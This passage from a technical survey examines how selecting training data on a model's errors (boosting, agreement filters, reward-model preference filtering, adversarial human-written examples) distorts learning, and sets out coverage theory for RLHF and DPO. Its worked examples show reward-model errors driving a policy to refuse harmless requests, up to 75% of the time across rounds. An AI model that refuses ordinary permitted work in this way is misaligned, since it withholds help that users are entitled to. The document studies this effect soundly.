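Boosting, an older technique that also concentrates on a model's errors, has this weakness. AdaBoost, the best-known version, trains a series of simple classifiers and combines their votes. After each round, it raises the weight of the examples the latest classifier got wrong until they hold half the total weight. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the first classifier disagrees with only those labels, the mislabelled examples make up half the weight in the next round. This has the same effect as keeping every contradiction and about one agreement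 in 19.

Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared boosting with bagging, which trains each classifier on a random resample of the data. Boosting was more accurate when the labels had little or no noise, but bagging was much better when noise was substantial. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved a stronger result for a broad class of boosting algorithms that includes AdaBoost. For any nonzero rate of random label errors, there is a simple dataset that such an algorithm learns well when the labels are clean, but classifies no better than chance when they contain errors at that rate. Stopping training early does not prevent this.

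Later work narrowed the conclusion. In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) attribute the failure to the linear separators in Long and Servedio's proof rather than to the boosting algorithms. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which a different booster, BrownBoost, resisted the noise. BrownBoost can stop trying to fit examples that it repeatedly gets wrong. This helps if those examples are mislabelled, but an algorithm given only the labels can't distinguish a repeated labelling mistake from a sincere minority view.

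### Asking others to confirm the verdict

Selecting a model's errors also brings in questions on which people disagree. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies AFLite, an algorithm that makes a dataset harder by removing the examples whose labels are easy to predict. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of the examples, and removes those the classifiers usually label correctly. The team applied it to four test sets, using 18 language models in turn.

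Phang and colleagues had five annotators' individual verdicts on each example in two of the test sets. The stronger the language model behind the filter, the less the annotators agreed on the examples that remained. Agreement was consistently high on the examples that AFLite removed in its first round. The team could not tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. The filtering also made model comparisons unreliable. On one test set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% with the strongest filter. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model typically dropped several places when the filter used that model.

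The usual safeguard is to keep a contradiction only if further annotators confirm it. Adversarial NLI uses this safeguard for its dataset of examples that fool a language model. If a share d of people hold a view and the annotators judge independently, one writer and two verifiers will all support it with probability d³. A view held by 10% of people is therefore kept 1 time in 1,000, and a view held by 95% is kept 86% of the time. The safeguard removes a considered opinion held by 10% of people as often as a careless mistake that each annotator has a 10% chance of making.

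An evenly split question survives one time in eight. Because the developer started from contradictions, every surviving example has the answer that contradicts the model, supported by three votes to none. If the developer had applied the same test to all answers, unanimous votes for each side would have been equally common.

Annotators' views are often not independent. If the writer and verifiers all come from a community in which 80% hold the view, the view survives about half the time, whatever the rest of the population thinks. The choice of annotators then determines which minority views appear unanimous in the data.

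### Overconfidence on ambiguous questions

Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, tested whether data that has gone through both steps makes a model too sure of itself. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained the same type of language model, RoBERTa-large, in three ways:

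- on about 943,000 examples from two datasets whose writers did not try to fool a model
- on about 163,000 examples from Adversarial NLI
- on both sets together.

The test data were 3,113 examples with 100 human labels each, so Li and Michael could compare a model's probabilities with the actual split of opinion. They measured accuracy against a randomly chosen annotator and against the most common label. They measured confidence with perplexity, which is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one label and 3 when it spreads its probability evenly over three. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the annotators' votes, which is zero for a perfect match. They checked calibration too, meaning whether a model is right 80% of the time when it gives its answers 80% probability.

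The three models had similar accuracy at every level of human agreement. But the model trained only on adversarial data had very low perplexity on many more examples, and its perplexity rose less as the annotators became more divided. It also diverged much further from the annotators' votes, especially on the most ambiguous examples. When it gave an answer more than 80% probability, its calibration was significantly worse than the other models' on test examples from one source. On examples from the other source, the difference was borderline and appeared only at the highest confidence levels.

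The model trained on both sets showed no comparable problem. Li and Michael therefore see no cause for alarm about standard practice, which usually includes ordinary data, but they do not know how much ordinary data is needed.

Their experiment does not isolate the agreement filter as the cause. The writers may have looked for clear-cut errors, so that the examples were unambiguous before anyone verified them. The test examples also came from the same sources as the ordinary training data, which put the adversarial model at a disadvantage. Li and Michael reply that this mismatch should have reduced the adversarial model's accuracy too. Training on the adversarial examples that the verifiers rejected would be a more direct test.

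### Reward models and contested preferences

Developers of reward models use similar filters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset for which three to five annotators usually compared each pair of replies on a scale from −3 to 3. The team kept the three most similar scores for each pair. It then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed by more than two points, and the 22% with an average near zero. With scores of −2, 2, 2 and 3, for example, the team would drop the −2 and record the pair as a clear preference. These steps raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88.

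A reward model trained on the filtered data led a public ranking of more than 140 models in October 2024, so the filter did not prevent strong benchmark results. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) keeps the same rules, explaining that large disagreement suggests either that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important.

For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual verdicts behind two preference datasets, including disagreements omitted from the published version of one. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers examined samples of these pairs and found that factors such as length, format or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the replies contributed to disagreement in 14% of the sampled pairs from one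 dataset and 24% from the other. Annotators also disagreed about whether and how to refuse.

Standard reward models were about as decisive on these contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between the two replies' scores could identify a contested pair. Reward models trained on majority votes achieved 0.46 and 0.48 on the two datasets, where guessing would achieve 0.5. Training on every annotator's vote did not help, and those models achieved 0.44 and 0.49. Keeping the dissenting votes is therefore not enough to identify contested pairs if the model can only give each reply a single score.

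A reward model that predicted both an average score and a spread for each reply did better, at 0.62 and 0.58, and picked the preferred reply just as accurately. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that comparisons alone cannot determine both quantities. For example, doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices the same. The method therefore adds two rough labels for each reply, one for whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold and one for whether it exceeds a higher threshold.

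A developer can also use overruled cases to decide which other cases to label. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, during the first stage of building a dataset of 26 million preference pairs. For every pair that their reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs and had language models label them afresh, guided by human-labelled examples. Pairs that the reward model got right also led to new ones, but fewer as its confidence rose. The earlier verdicts determined which pairs to label, but the new labels entered the data whether or not they contradicted the model. One resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model outperformed all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks. This is good evidence that searching near a model's errors can help, although benchmarks with one preferred answer per question provide little evidence about contested cases.

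### Questions on which people legitimately differ

For a factual question, removing dissent usually brings the data closer to the truth. Many questions about how a model should behave have no factual answer, and the developer also needs to know how opinion is split. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied posts that three annotators had each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. A classifier trained on majority votes matched the majority on 80% of the posts where the annotators agreed and 58% of those where they disagreed. When it was wrong about a post that annotators had split between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was still 71%.

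The annotators seem to have read these divided posts carefully. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, both annotators marked substantially overlapping words as their reason. This suggests that they set different thresholds for the labels, although three annotators per post are too few to rule out carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)* cautions against treating every dissenting vote as a value, since some annotators answer without having a settled preference.

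People may also find several answers acceptable, but a record of only the winning reply hides this. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three replies to each of 107 value-laden prompts, with three participants per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more participants. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and random acceptance at that rate would produce a figure close to 79%. The result therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer, but not that the answers they accept follow cultural lines. If a reviewer replaces one acceptable answer with another, a preference pair still marks the original as worse.

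A developer may have good reason to adopt one answer even when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues mention refusing whenever any user thinks the model should refuse, a policy that deliberately lets a small minority decide. Keeping only overruled cases can produce the same behaviour without anyone choosing it. To tell whether a refusal comes from such a policy or is a side effect of how cases were selected, the developer needs to know how many reviewers approved of the model's previous answer.

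## What preference data determine outside the situations they cover

Selecting data on the verdict distorts the answers to questions in the data. A reward model still produces scores for questions missing from the data, and the policy's training uses those scores. The theory of preference learning describes how wrong they can be and what limits their effect.

### What a comparison determines

Most preference learning relies on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every reply y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that a judge prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ with probability

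P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

If one reply's reward is one point higher than another's, judges prefer it 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 2 and 1 fit the judgements as well as rewards of 102 and 101.

Developers train a reward model by finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds one term to the training loss, and that term depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine that constant. This is harmless when a policy chooses among replies to the same prompt, because the constant shifts all their scores equally.

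Missing comparisons are a more serious gap. If judges compare reply A with B and reply C with D, the data don't determine whether A is better than C. A prompt outside the data adds no terms to the loss, so two reward models can have the same training loss but rank the replies to that prompt in opposite orders.

### The coverage coefficient

Let a situation s be a prompt together with a reply. Let d(s) be the share of the data in that situation, p(s) the share of the trained policy's output there, and e(s) the size of the reward model's error. The coverage coefficient C is the largest value of p(s)/d(s). Since p(s) is never more than C × d(s),

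average error under the policy ≤ C × average error under the data.

Suppose 1% of the comparisons concern one kind of task, and the reward error is 1 on that task and 0.01 on everything else. The average error over the data is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02. A policy that spends half its time on the task has an average error of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.5. Here C, the largest ratio of the policy's share of a task to the data's share, is 0.5/0.01 = 50, so the upper bound on the policy's average error is 50 × 0.02, or about 1. If no comparisons concern the task, C is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error. The error could still be small, but we couldn't tell from the data.

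Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, multiply the root-mean-square error by a less pessimistic coefficient, the square root of the average of (p/d)² over the data. In the example, the coefficient is about 5 and the root-mean-square error is about 0.1, and their product almost exactly matches the policy's true error.

Tang and colleagues also split their coefficient into a factor for the mismatch in prompts and a factor for the mismatch in replies. Disagreement-driven curation directly affects the prompt factor. Suppose that 99% of real requests are ordinary and 1% are of a kind that often makes the model fail, while the curated data contain 5% ordinary requests and 95% of the other kind. Ordinary requests are then about 20 times as common in use as in the data, and the prompt factor is 4.4. If the data contained no ordinary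 requests, the factor would be infinite.

The policy may already handle ordinary requests well, but the reward model's training data contain no record of this. If the reward model scores good responses to these requests too low, reinforcement learning will move the policy away from them.

### How much coverage offline and online methods need

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare DPO, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons, with RLHF, in which the policy generates new replies during training. Both aim to maximise

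J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's replies. It grows as the policy favours replies that the reference rarely gives. The constant β scales this penalty.

DPO treats β × log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) stays below some limit C for every possible policy π. The loss in J is then at most on the order of C√ε, where ε is the mean squared reward error on the reference model's replies. Without global coverage, a policy can fit the data well and still be arbitrarily bad.

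Their counterexample has three possible replies, and the reference model gives only the first two. Suppose it gives each of them half the time, and the ideal policy gives them 80% and 20% of the time. A policy that gives them 40% and 10% of the time, and the third reply 50%, has the same 4-to-1 ratio and therefore the same DPO loss. The formal proof makes it harder for DPO to fail by requiring the implied rewards themselves to be accurate to within √ε. Even so, a share of 1 − exp(−√ε/β) of the probability can move to the third reply. With β at 0.1 and a reward error of 0.1, that share is 63%.

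A low training error therefore does not guarantee a good policy. The proof shows that some policies that fit the data are bad, but not that DPO training usually finds one. It also relies on a reference model that never gives the third reply. Real language models assign every text some probability, so C is finite for them, though it can be enormous.

RLHF has some protection, because the penalty applies to the third reply as soon as the policy starts to produce it. Song and colleagues prove a similar bound for RLHF that requires coverage only of policies with a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference, where R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. This requirement is weaker, but may not be weak enough to be useful. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, the limit is 20, so a policy could stay within it while always giving a reply that the reference model gives about once in 500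 million times. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence can still allow errors to grow exponentially.

Both results also assume that the prompts in the data come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use. They apply to new replies to the kinds of prompt in the data, and give no guarantee for kinds of prompt that a developer left out.

As a practical remedy, Song and colleagues propose adding a KL penalty, measured on the model's own replies, to DPO. This requires no additional labels. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%.

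### What holds behaviour in place

The KL penalty most explicitly keeps the policy close to the reference model. The policy that maximises J multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward model gives every reply to a prompt the same score, the policy keeps its original behaviour on that prompt.

Outside the data, however, nothing in particular leads a reward model to give equal scores. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmless request 2% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores refusal 0.5 points higher than compliance. With β at 0.1, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of exp(5), or 148, and the policy refuses 75% of the time. The penalty limits how far a given score can move the policy, but it applies in the same way to well-founded and accidental scores.

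The KL penalty also does little to stop a policy from dropping good behaviour. Suppose the reference model answers an ambiguous request with a clarifying question 10% of the time. A policy that never asks, but keeps its other responses in the same proportions, has a KL divergence of only 0.105 from the reference model. With β at 0.1, a gain of about 0.01 in reward would offset the penalty.

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness in language models trained on mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues continued reinforcement learning from a model's best point, using penalties of different sizes (β). With β up to 0.1, performance on a held-out test eventually fell. With β at 1, it was stable but stopped improving. Adding one correct answer from the reference model to each group of answers the current model produced for a problem prevented the fall. Keeping approved replies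 in the training data would be a similar step in preference learning, although Huang and colleagues used answers that software could check and did not test human preferences.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also suggests that the KL penalty isn't the main protection. It reports that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting of earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does, mainly because the model trains on its own outputs and less because of the penalty. The paper explains this only with a simplified model and calls for further theory.

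Comparisons in one situation can also determine learned values in another when the two share internal features. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, a reward model uses two features. Reply A has one unit of the first, reply C has one unit of the second, and reply B has half a unit of each. If comparisons show that B beats A by 2 points, C must beat A by 4, even though C was never compared with anything. In a simulation with 100 replies and 16 shared features, Song and colleagues used comparisons among only 50 of the replies. Both DPO and reinforcement learning correctly raised the probability of the best reply, which was outside those 50. In a second simulation without shared features, DPO raised the average probability of replies outside the data, whether those replies were good or bad.

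Shared features can also cause a model to generalize wrongly. Suppose a reward model gives compliance a score of zero and refusal a score of a, plus a further b if the request is harmful. If all the comparisons concern harmful requests, and they show that refusal should score 3 points higher than compliance, the data establish only that a + b = 3. On harmless requests refusal scores a, which could be any number. Training adjusts a and b equally because they always occur together in the data. If both start at zero, both end at 1.5, and the model predicts that people will prefer refusal to compliance 82% of the time when a request is harmless.

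The result also depends on what the model learned before. If pretraining and earlier fine-tuning left a at −3 and b at 0, the model starts out predicting that people prefer refusal for only 5% of harmless requests. The same new comparisons then raise a to 0, b to 3 and the prediction to 50%. The earlier learning still has an effect, but training only on harmful requests has removed much of it. A few comparisons on harmless requests would determine a directly. A real model has far more features, and how trained models behave in such cases has to be tested by experiment.

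### How agreed behaviour drifts across rounds

Under disagreement-driven curation, small shifts in a model's behaviour can accumulate over rounds of training. In the first round, training on the model's failures slightly changes its behaviour in other situations. If the change is too small to cause visible failures, the next round also contains no labels for those situations, and training can push the behaviour further in the same direction.

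The total drift depends on which model serves as the reference. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference and the reward model stays the same, the factor exp(r/β) applies again in every round and becomes exp(Kr/β) after K rounds (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*). With enough rounds, the policy gives only the highest-scoring reply. If the original model remains the reference, the factor applies only once.

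Suppose again that the original model refuses a harmless request 2% of the time, but the reward model scores refusal only 0.1 points too high. With β at 0.1, the refusal rate changes as follows.

| Reference model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Previous policy | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% | 75% |

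In the second row's case, disagreement-driven curation can eventually correct itself, because frequent refusals of harmless requests are also failures, but only if someone tests harmless requests or users' complaints reach the developer. A red team that sends only harmful requests would record steady improvement. A fixed reference limits the drift caused by a constant error, but not the drift caused by a reward model that gets worse between rounds.

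### Active selection that tracks coverage

Some recent methods choose comparisons by both disagreement and coverage. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) collect separate labels for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They score each possible label by |q − p| times a measure of novelty, where q is the policy's implied probability that the first reply wins and p is an estimate of the probability that the annotator will choose it. If q and p are both 0.9, the score is zero, however unfamiliar the situation.

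The same factor |q − p| determines how much a labelled pair adds to the record of what the data cover. The method therefore tracks coverage of the ways labels could change the policy rather than the situations users will bring. Vu and colleagues state that their measure is "not a guarantee on the policy's generalization". In their tests, the method had a higher average reward than random selection in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It keeps the original policy as its reference and picks the first 300 of its 1,800 labelled pairs at random, but each later round trains the policy only on that round's labels.

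*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for skipping agreed pairs. The paper's algorithm concentrates on pairs where it is still unclear which reply people prefer. It leaves a pair alone once the winner is clear, even if the size of the reward difference is very uncertain. With high probability, it predicts the winner of every pair in the pool, and it needs close to the theoretical minimum number of labels.

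The guarantee assumes that rewards depend linearly on known features and that no pair is an exact tie. It covers only which reply wins in each pair in the pool, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the reward difference. If a difference is known only to lie between 0.1 and 1, then with β = 0.1, reinforcement learning could raise the odds of the better reply by a factor of 2.7 to 22,000.

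Kim and colleagues propose a design that does not depend on disagreement. Half the comparisons come from the current policy, and half come from a fixed set of prompts and replies chosen to keep the reward model's uncertainty low across all possible prompts and replies. They prove that two rounds are enough to get close to the ideal policy and that the number of labels needed does not depend on C. But the design requires known features and a calculation for every possible prompt, so it is more useful as a benchmark for theory than as a procedure for open-ended chat.

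### Collecting data from the current policy

A common reply to concerns about coverage is that developers can collect new comparisons from the current policy in each round. This addresses a weakness of fixed datasets that Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*: comparisons between prepared replies can't measure how often a model would ask for clarification instead of answering, because that depends on what the model generates.

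Kim and colleagues provide the best theoretical case for sampling from the current policy. If the first batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the ideal one and its replies cover the ideal policy's replies better, which makes the next batch more informative. To reach an error of ε, a method that samples only from the original model needs on the order of C/ε² labels. Sampling from the current policy needs about C × log(1/ε), plus a term that grows as 1/ε² but does not involve C. Ignoring constants, if C is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, the first method needs 100,000 labels and the second needs about 2,400.

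The proof assumes that every batch draws its prompts from the same distribution as real use, that the labels follow the true preferences, and that every comparison stays in the data. Disagreement-driven curation breaks the first assumption when it selects the prompts, and the third when it keeps only overruled replies. In Tang and colleagues' terms, sampling from the current policy reduces the mismatch in replies but not the mismatch in prompts. In the earlier example, the prompt factor would still be 4.4, or infinite if the data contained no ordinary requests.

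Retraining the reward model can also create new errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that a change in the policy affects both its current score and the data used to train the next reward model. Standard RLHF accounts for only the first effect. They argue that the policy can therefore exploit the reward model's errors, and that training on the resulting outputs can reinforce those errors.

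In the simulation, a small reward model was trained on the latest 50 examples. Each round added five new ones, so no example stayed for more than ten rounds. The policy first approached the best output and then drifted away from it. A correction for the second effect prevented the drift, but it used the true reward, which a real developer does not know. A version for language models that did not use the true reward to choose replies had a small advantage over standard RLHF, winning on 242 test questions, losing on 201 and tying on 374. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and using a larger model often reduced it. The proof also assumes that each dataset has a single best reward model, which is not generally true of large neural networks.

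Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found more encouraging results over four rounds of RLHF, with a large reward model standing in for human judges. The policy generally exploited errors in its reward model less with each round, although it still did so to some extent at the end. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also robust, while policies started from other points often failed to recover from early mistakes. They did not filter the comparisons by disagreement, so these results support sampling from the current policy when developers also keep the earlier data and the agreements.

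A random stream like the one OpenAI used for its content filter would limit both kinds of mismatch. If a fraction m of the comparisons uses random prompts from real use and replies from the current policy, and the developer keeps them regardless of the verdict, then d(s) is at least m × p(s) everywhere and C is at most 1/m. A 10% random share keeps C at or below 10, however the developer selects the other 90%. This bound stops holding as the policy or its users change, so each round needs new random examples. It also limits only the average error. A reward error of 1 on one request in 10,000 would add just 0.0001 to that average, even if the request came from someone in danger.

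## Experiments in which people write examples to fool a model

Theory shows that disagreement-driven curation can distort what a model learns, but not how much it does so in practice. Between 2019 and 2022, several teams tested this by paying people to write examples that a model would get wrong, then training new models on those examples. They used BERT, RoBERTa and similar language models, which pick a label or mark an answer in a passage rather than write replies. These models are far weaker than current chat assistants, so the effect sizes are mainly of historical interest. But some experiments also collected ordinary data under the same conditions, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the method from that of the task.

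### How the collection works

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected data for natural language inference, in which a model judges how one text relates to another. Each round worked as follows:

1. A crowdworker received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to fit that label.
2. A live model classified the sentence, and the writer saw the probability it gave each label.
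3. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
4. If the model chose a different label, two other people checked the example, and a third settled any disagreement. Writers earned a bonus for each confirmed failure.
5. The team trained a new model on the collected examples together with existing data, and used it in the next round.

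Over three rounds, the writers produced about 169,000 examples. The models disagreed with the writers' labels on 18.5% of them, but the checkers confirmed failures in only 9.5% of all examples. The confirmed share of apparent failures fell from 62% in the first round to 49% in the other two. This fits the earlier calculation that false failures make up a larger share of apparent failures as a model improves, although the passages also changed between rounds. Models trained on unconfirmed failures did much worse than models trained on confirmed ones, and those trained on unconfirmed failures from the later rounds did no better than chance.

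People wrote every example in Adversarial NLI to try to fool a model, but the models classified more than 80% of the examples correctly. The training set includes both successful and unsuccessful attempts, while the test sets contain only examples confirmed to have fooled a model.

Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench to run the same process for other tasks. Writers on the platform can also see which words most influenced the model's answer. Collecting examples this way costs more than ordinary collection. An Adversarial NLI example costs about $1, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for checked examples in two standard datasets. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that text written to beat a model may be unnatural. They also warn that writers may concentrate on one weakness while newer models lose what was learned in earlier rounds.

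### The effect of a stronger opponent

For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues had crowdworkers read a Wikipedia passage, write a question about it and highlight the answer. The team kept a question only if the model failed it, meaning that the model's answer had too few words in common with the writer's. They did this separately with three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 10,000 training questions for each.

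The team then trained RoBERTa on each set and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 10,000 questions from SQuAD, a standard dataset whose writers had no model to beat. The scores below measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, out of 100. Natural Questions was also collected without a model to beat, while the writers of DROP had to beat a BiDAF model.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP |
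|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Beat BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

Training RoBERTa on questions that fooled the weakest model lowered its score on SQuAD only slightly and raised its scores on the other two datasets. Scores on both ordinary datasets fell as the model that writers had to fool became stronger. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a stronger model pushes writers further from ordinary questions. The adversarial sets had fewer answers that were dates, names or numbers, and their questions shared fewer phrases with the passage.

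Part of the decline may come from unanswerable questions. In the validation and test data, at least one of three checkers could answer 88% of the questions that beat BiDAF, but only 83% of those that beat RoBERTa. The team removed the unanswerable questions from these sets, but did not check the training questions individually.

Some failures were also specific to one trained copy of a model. When the team retrained BERT on the same data with a different random starting point, the new copy gave exactly the right answer to about 19% of the questions that the original had failed. A dataset of failures therefore includes errors specific to one training run as well as weaknesses that similar models share.

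### A randomised comparison

Writers who choose to try to fool a model may differ from those who don't. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, avoided this problem by assigning crowdworkers to groups at random. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model present.

All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Writers produced five questions per passage for a base payment of $0.75. Those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay. The study involved 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions, and each group produced about 50,000 questions.

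The team then built three matched training sets for each opponent. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, for example, the sets contained:

- those two questions
- two questions picked at random from the five
- two random questions about the same passage from the group with no model.

The three sets were therefore the same size and had the same number of questions about each passage. Each BERT set had about 11,300 training questions, and each ELECTRA set had about 14,600. The team trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on the sets, repeating each run ten times, and tested them on 12 outside datasets, including biomedical questions, school textbooks and news.

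BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 outside datasets when the team trained it on standard questions rather than adversarial ones. On BioASQ, the biomedical dataset, it gave exactly the right answer to 35.1% of the questions after training on standard data, compared with 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it. Training on adversarial questions gave better results on other adversarial tests and often helped on DROP, one of the 12 outside datasets.

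People wrote the random adversarial questions while trying to fool a model, but the questions weren't selected for success. This makes it possible to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the successes. The table gives the average share of exactly right answers across the 12 datasets, calculated from the published scores for the sets collected against BERT.

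| Model trained | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same writers | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.4% | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| RoBERTa | 38.0% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| ELECTRA | 29.5% | 34.5% | 35.9% |

Choosing adversarial questions at random, instead of keeping only those that fooled the model, closed 70% to 80% of the gap between training on standard questions and training on successful adversarial ones. Keeping only the successful questions therefore did more damage than asking people to try to fool the model. The benefit on adversarial tests did not depend on this selection. On the three test sets from *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa averaged 32.8% after training on questions that fooled BERT, 33.5% after training on random questions from the same writers, and 24.3% after training on standard questions. Kaushik and colleagues likewise conclude that trying to fool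 a model may matter more than succeeding.

Wrong labels could explain some of the damage. A mislabelled question is more likely to count as a model failure, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. The team discarded all of a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked questions were wrong, but kept writers with lower error rates.

The selection also changed what the questions were about. The next table shows how the questions in the validation sets for BERT began.

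| First word | Standard | Adversarial, random | Adversarial, fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Who | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| What | 37% | 44% | 52% |

Writers who faced BERT asked fewer "when" questions than the standard group, and keeping only the questions that fooled BERT halved the remaining share. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers learned to avoid asking for them. With ELECTRA, questions about dates also fell, from 223 in the standard set to 157 in the random adversarial set and 86 among the questions that fooled the model. A developer who looked only at the successful questions could not tell whether people rarely ask about dates or the model handles them well.

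Kaushik and colleagues suggest asking writers to edit existing questions instead of inventing their own. Dynabench's sentiment task offers some support for this, since writers who edited sentences from real reviews produced more varied text than those who wrote from scratch.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The randomised comparison covered a single round of collection. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what happens over many rounds. They returned to natural language inference, with two labels, and used only ten passages to make 20 rounds feasible. Separate groups of crowdworkers wrote sentences about the passages with no model, with a model that stayed the same throughout, or with a model that the team retrained after every round.

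Workers wrote 550 sentences per round in each condition, or 11,000 per condition in total. At least three other workers labelled each sentence, and the team dropped sentences without strong agreement. It kept the rest whether or not they had fooled the model. This left about 7,000 examples per condition, or roughly 700 for each passage.

For the main test, researchers wrote 1,000 new examples about the same ten passages without using a model, then removed 21 whose labels were unclear. Models trained on standard data did best over the first four rounds. Their accuracy then levelled off, while more adversarial data continued to improve accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the dynamic condition made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Each dynamic example cost about twice as much to collect, but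 the team judged the method more cost-effective.

The dynamic examples were more varied and complex, and contained fewer accidental clues to the right label. They were also useful for training ALBERT, a newer model that played no part in the collection. It reached 85.8% after training on the dynamic data and 83.1% after training on the standard data.

These results are compatible with those of Kaushik and colleagues. Their randomised comparison had only one round, and standard data also did better early in the 20-round experiment. Wallace and colleagues kept the unsuccessful attempts, so they avoided the selection step that caused most of the harm in the other study. They also started with a model already trained on large ordinary datasets.

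The two studies also used different tests. Wallace and colleagues tested models on new statements about passages the models had trained on, while Kaushik and colleagues mostly used new passages from other sources. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside datasets, the final models from all three conditions did about equally well and no better than the starting model, so twenty rounds of adversarial writing neither helped nor visibly hurt performance there.

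With only ten passages, writers can eventually raise most of the difficulties in each one. Wallace and colleagues hope the same would happen in a larger experiment with more passages, but their experiment cannot confirm this. People bring a chat assistant an open-ended range of situations, and no collection could gather 700 examples about each one. The experiment is good evidence that repeated adversarial collection can cover a small area thoroughly, but weak evidence about situations outside that area.

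### Limits on progress over repeated rounds

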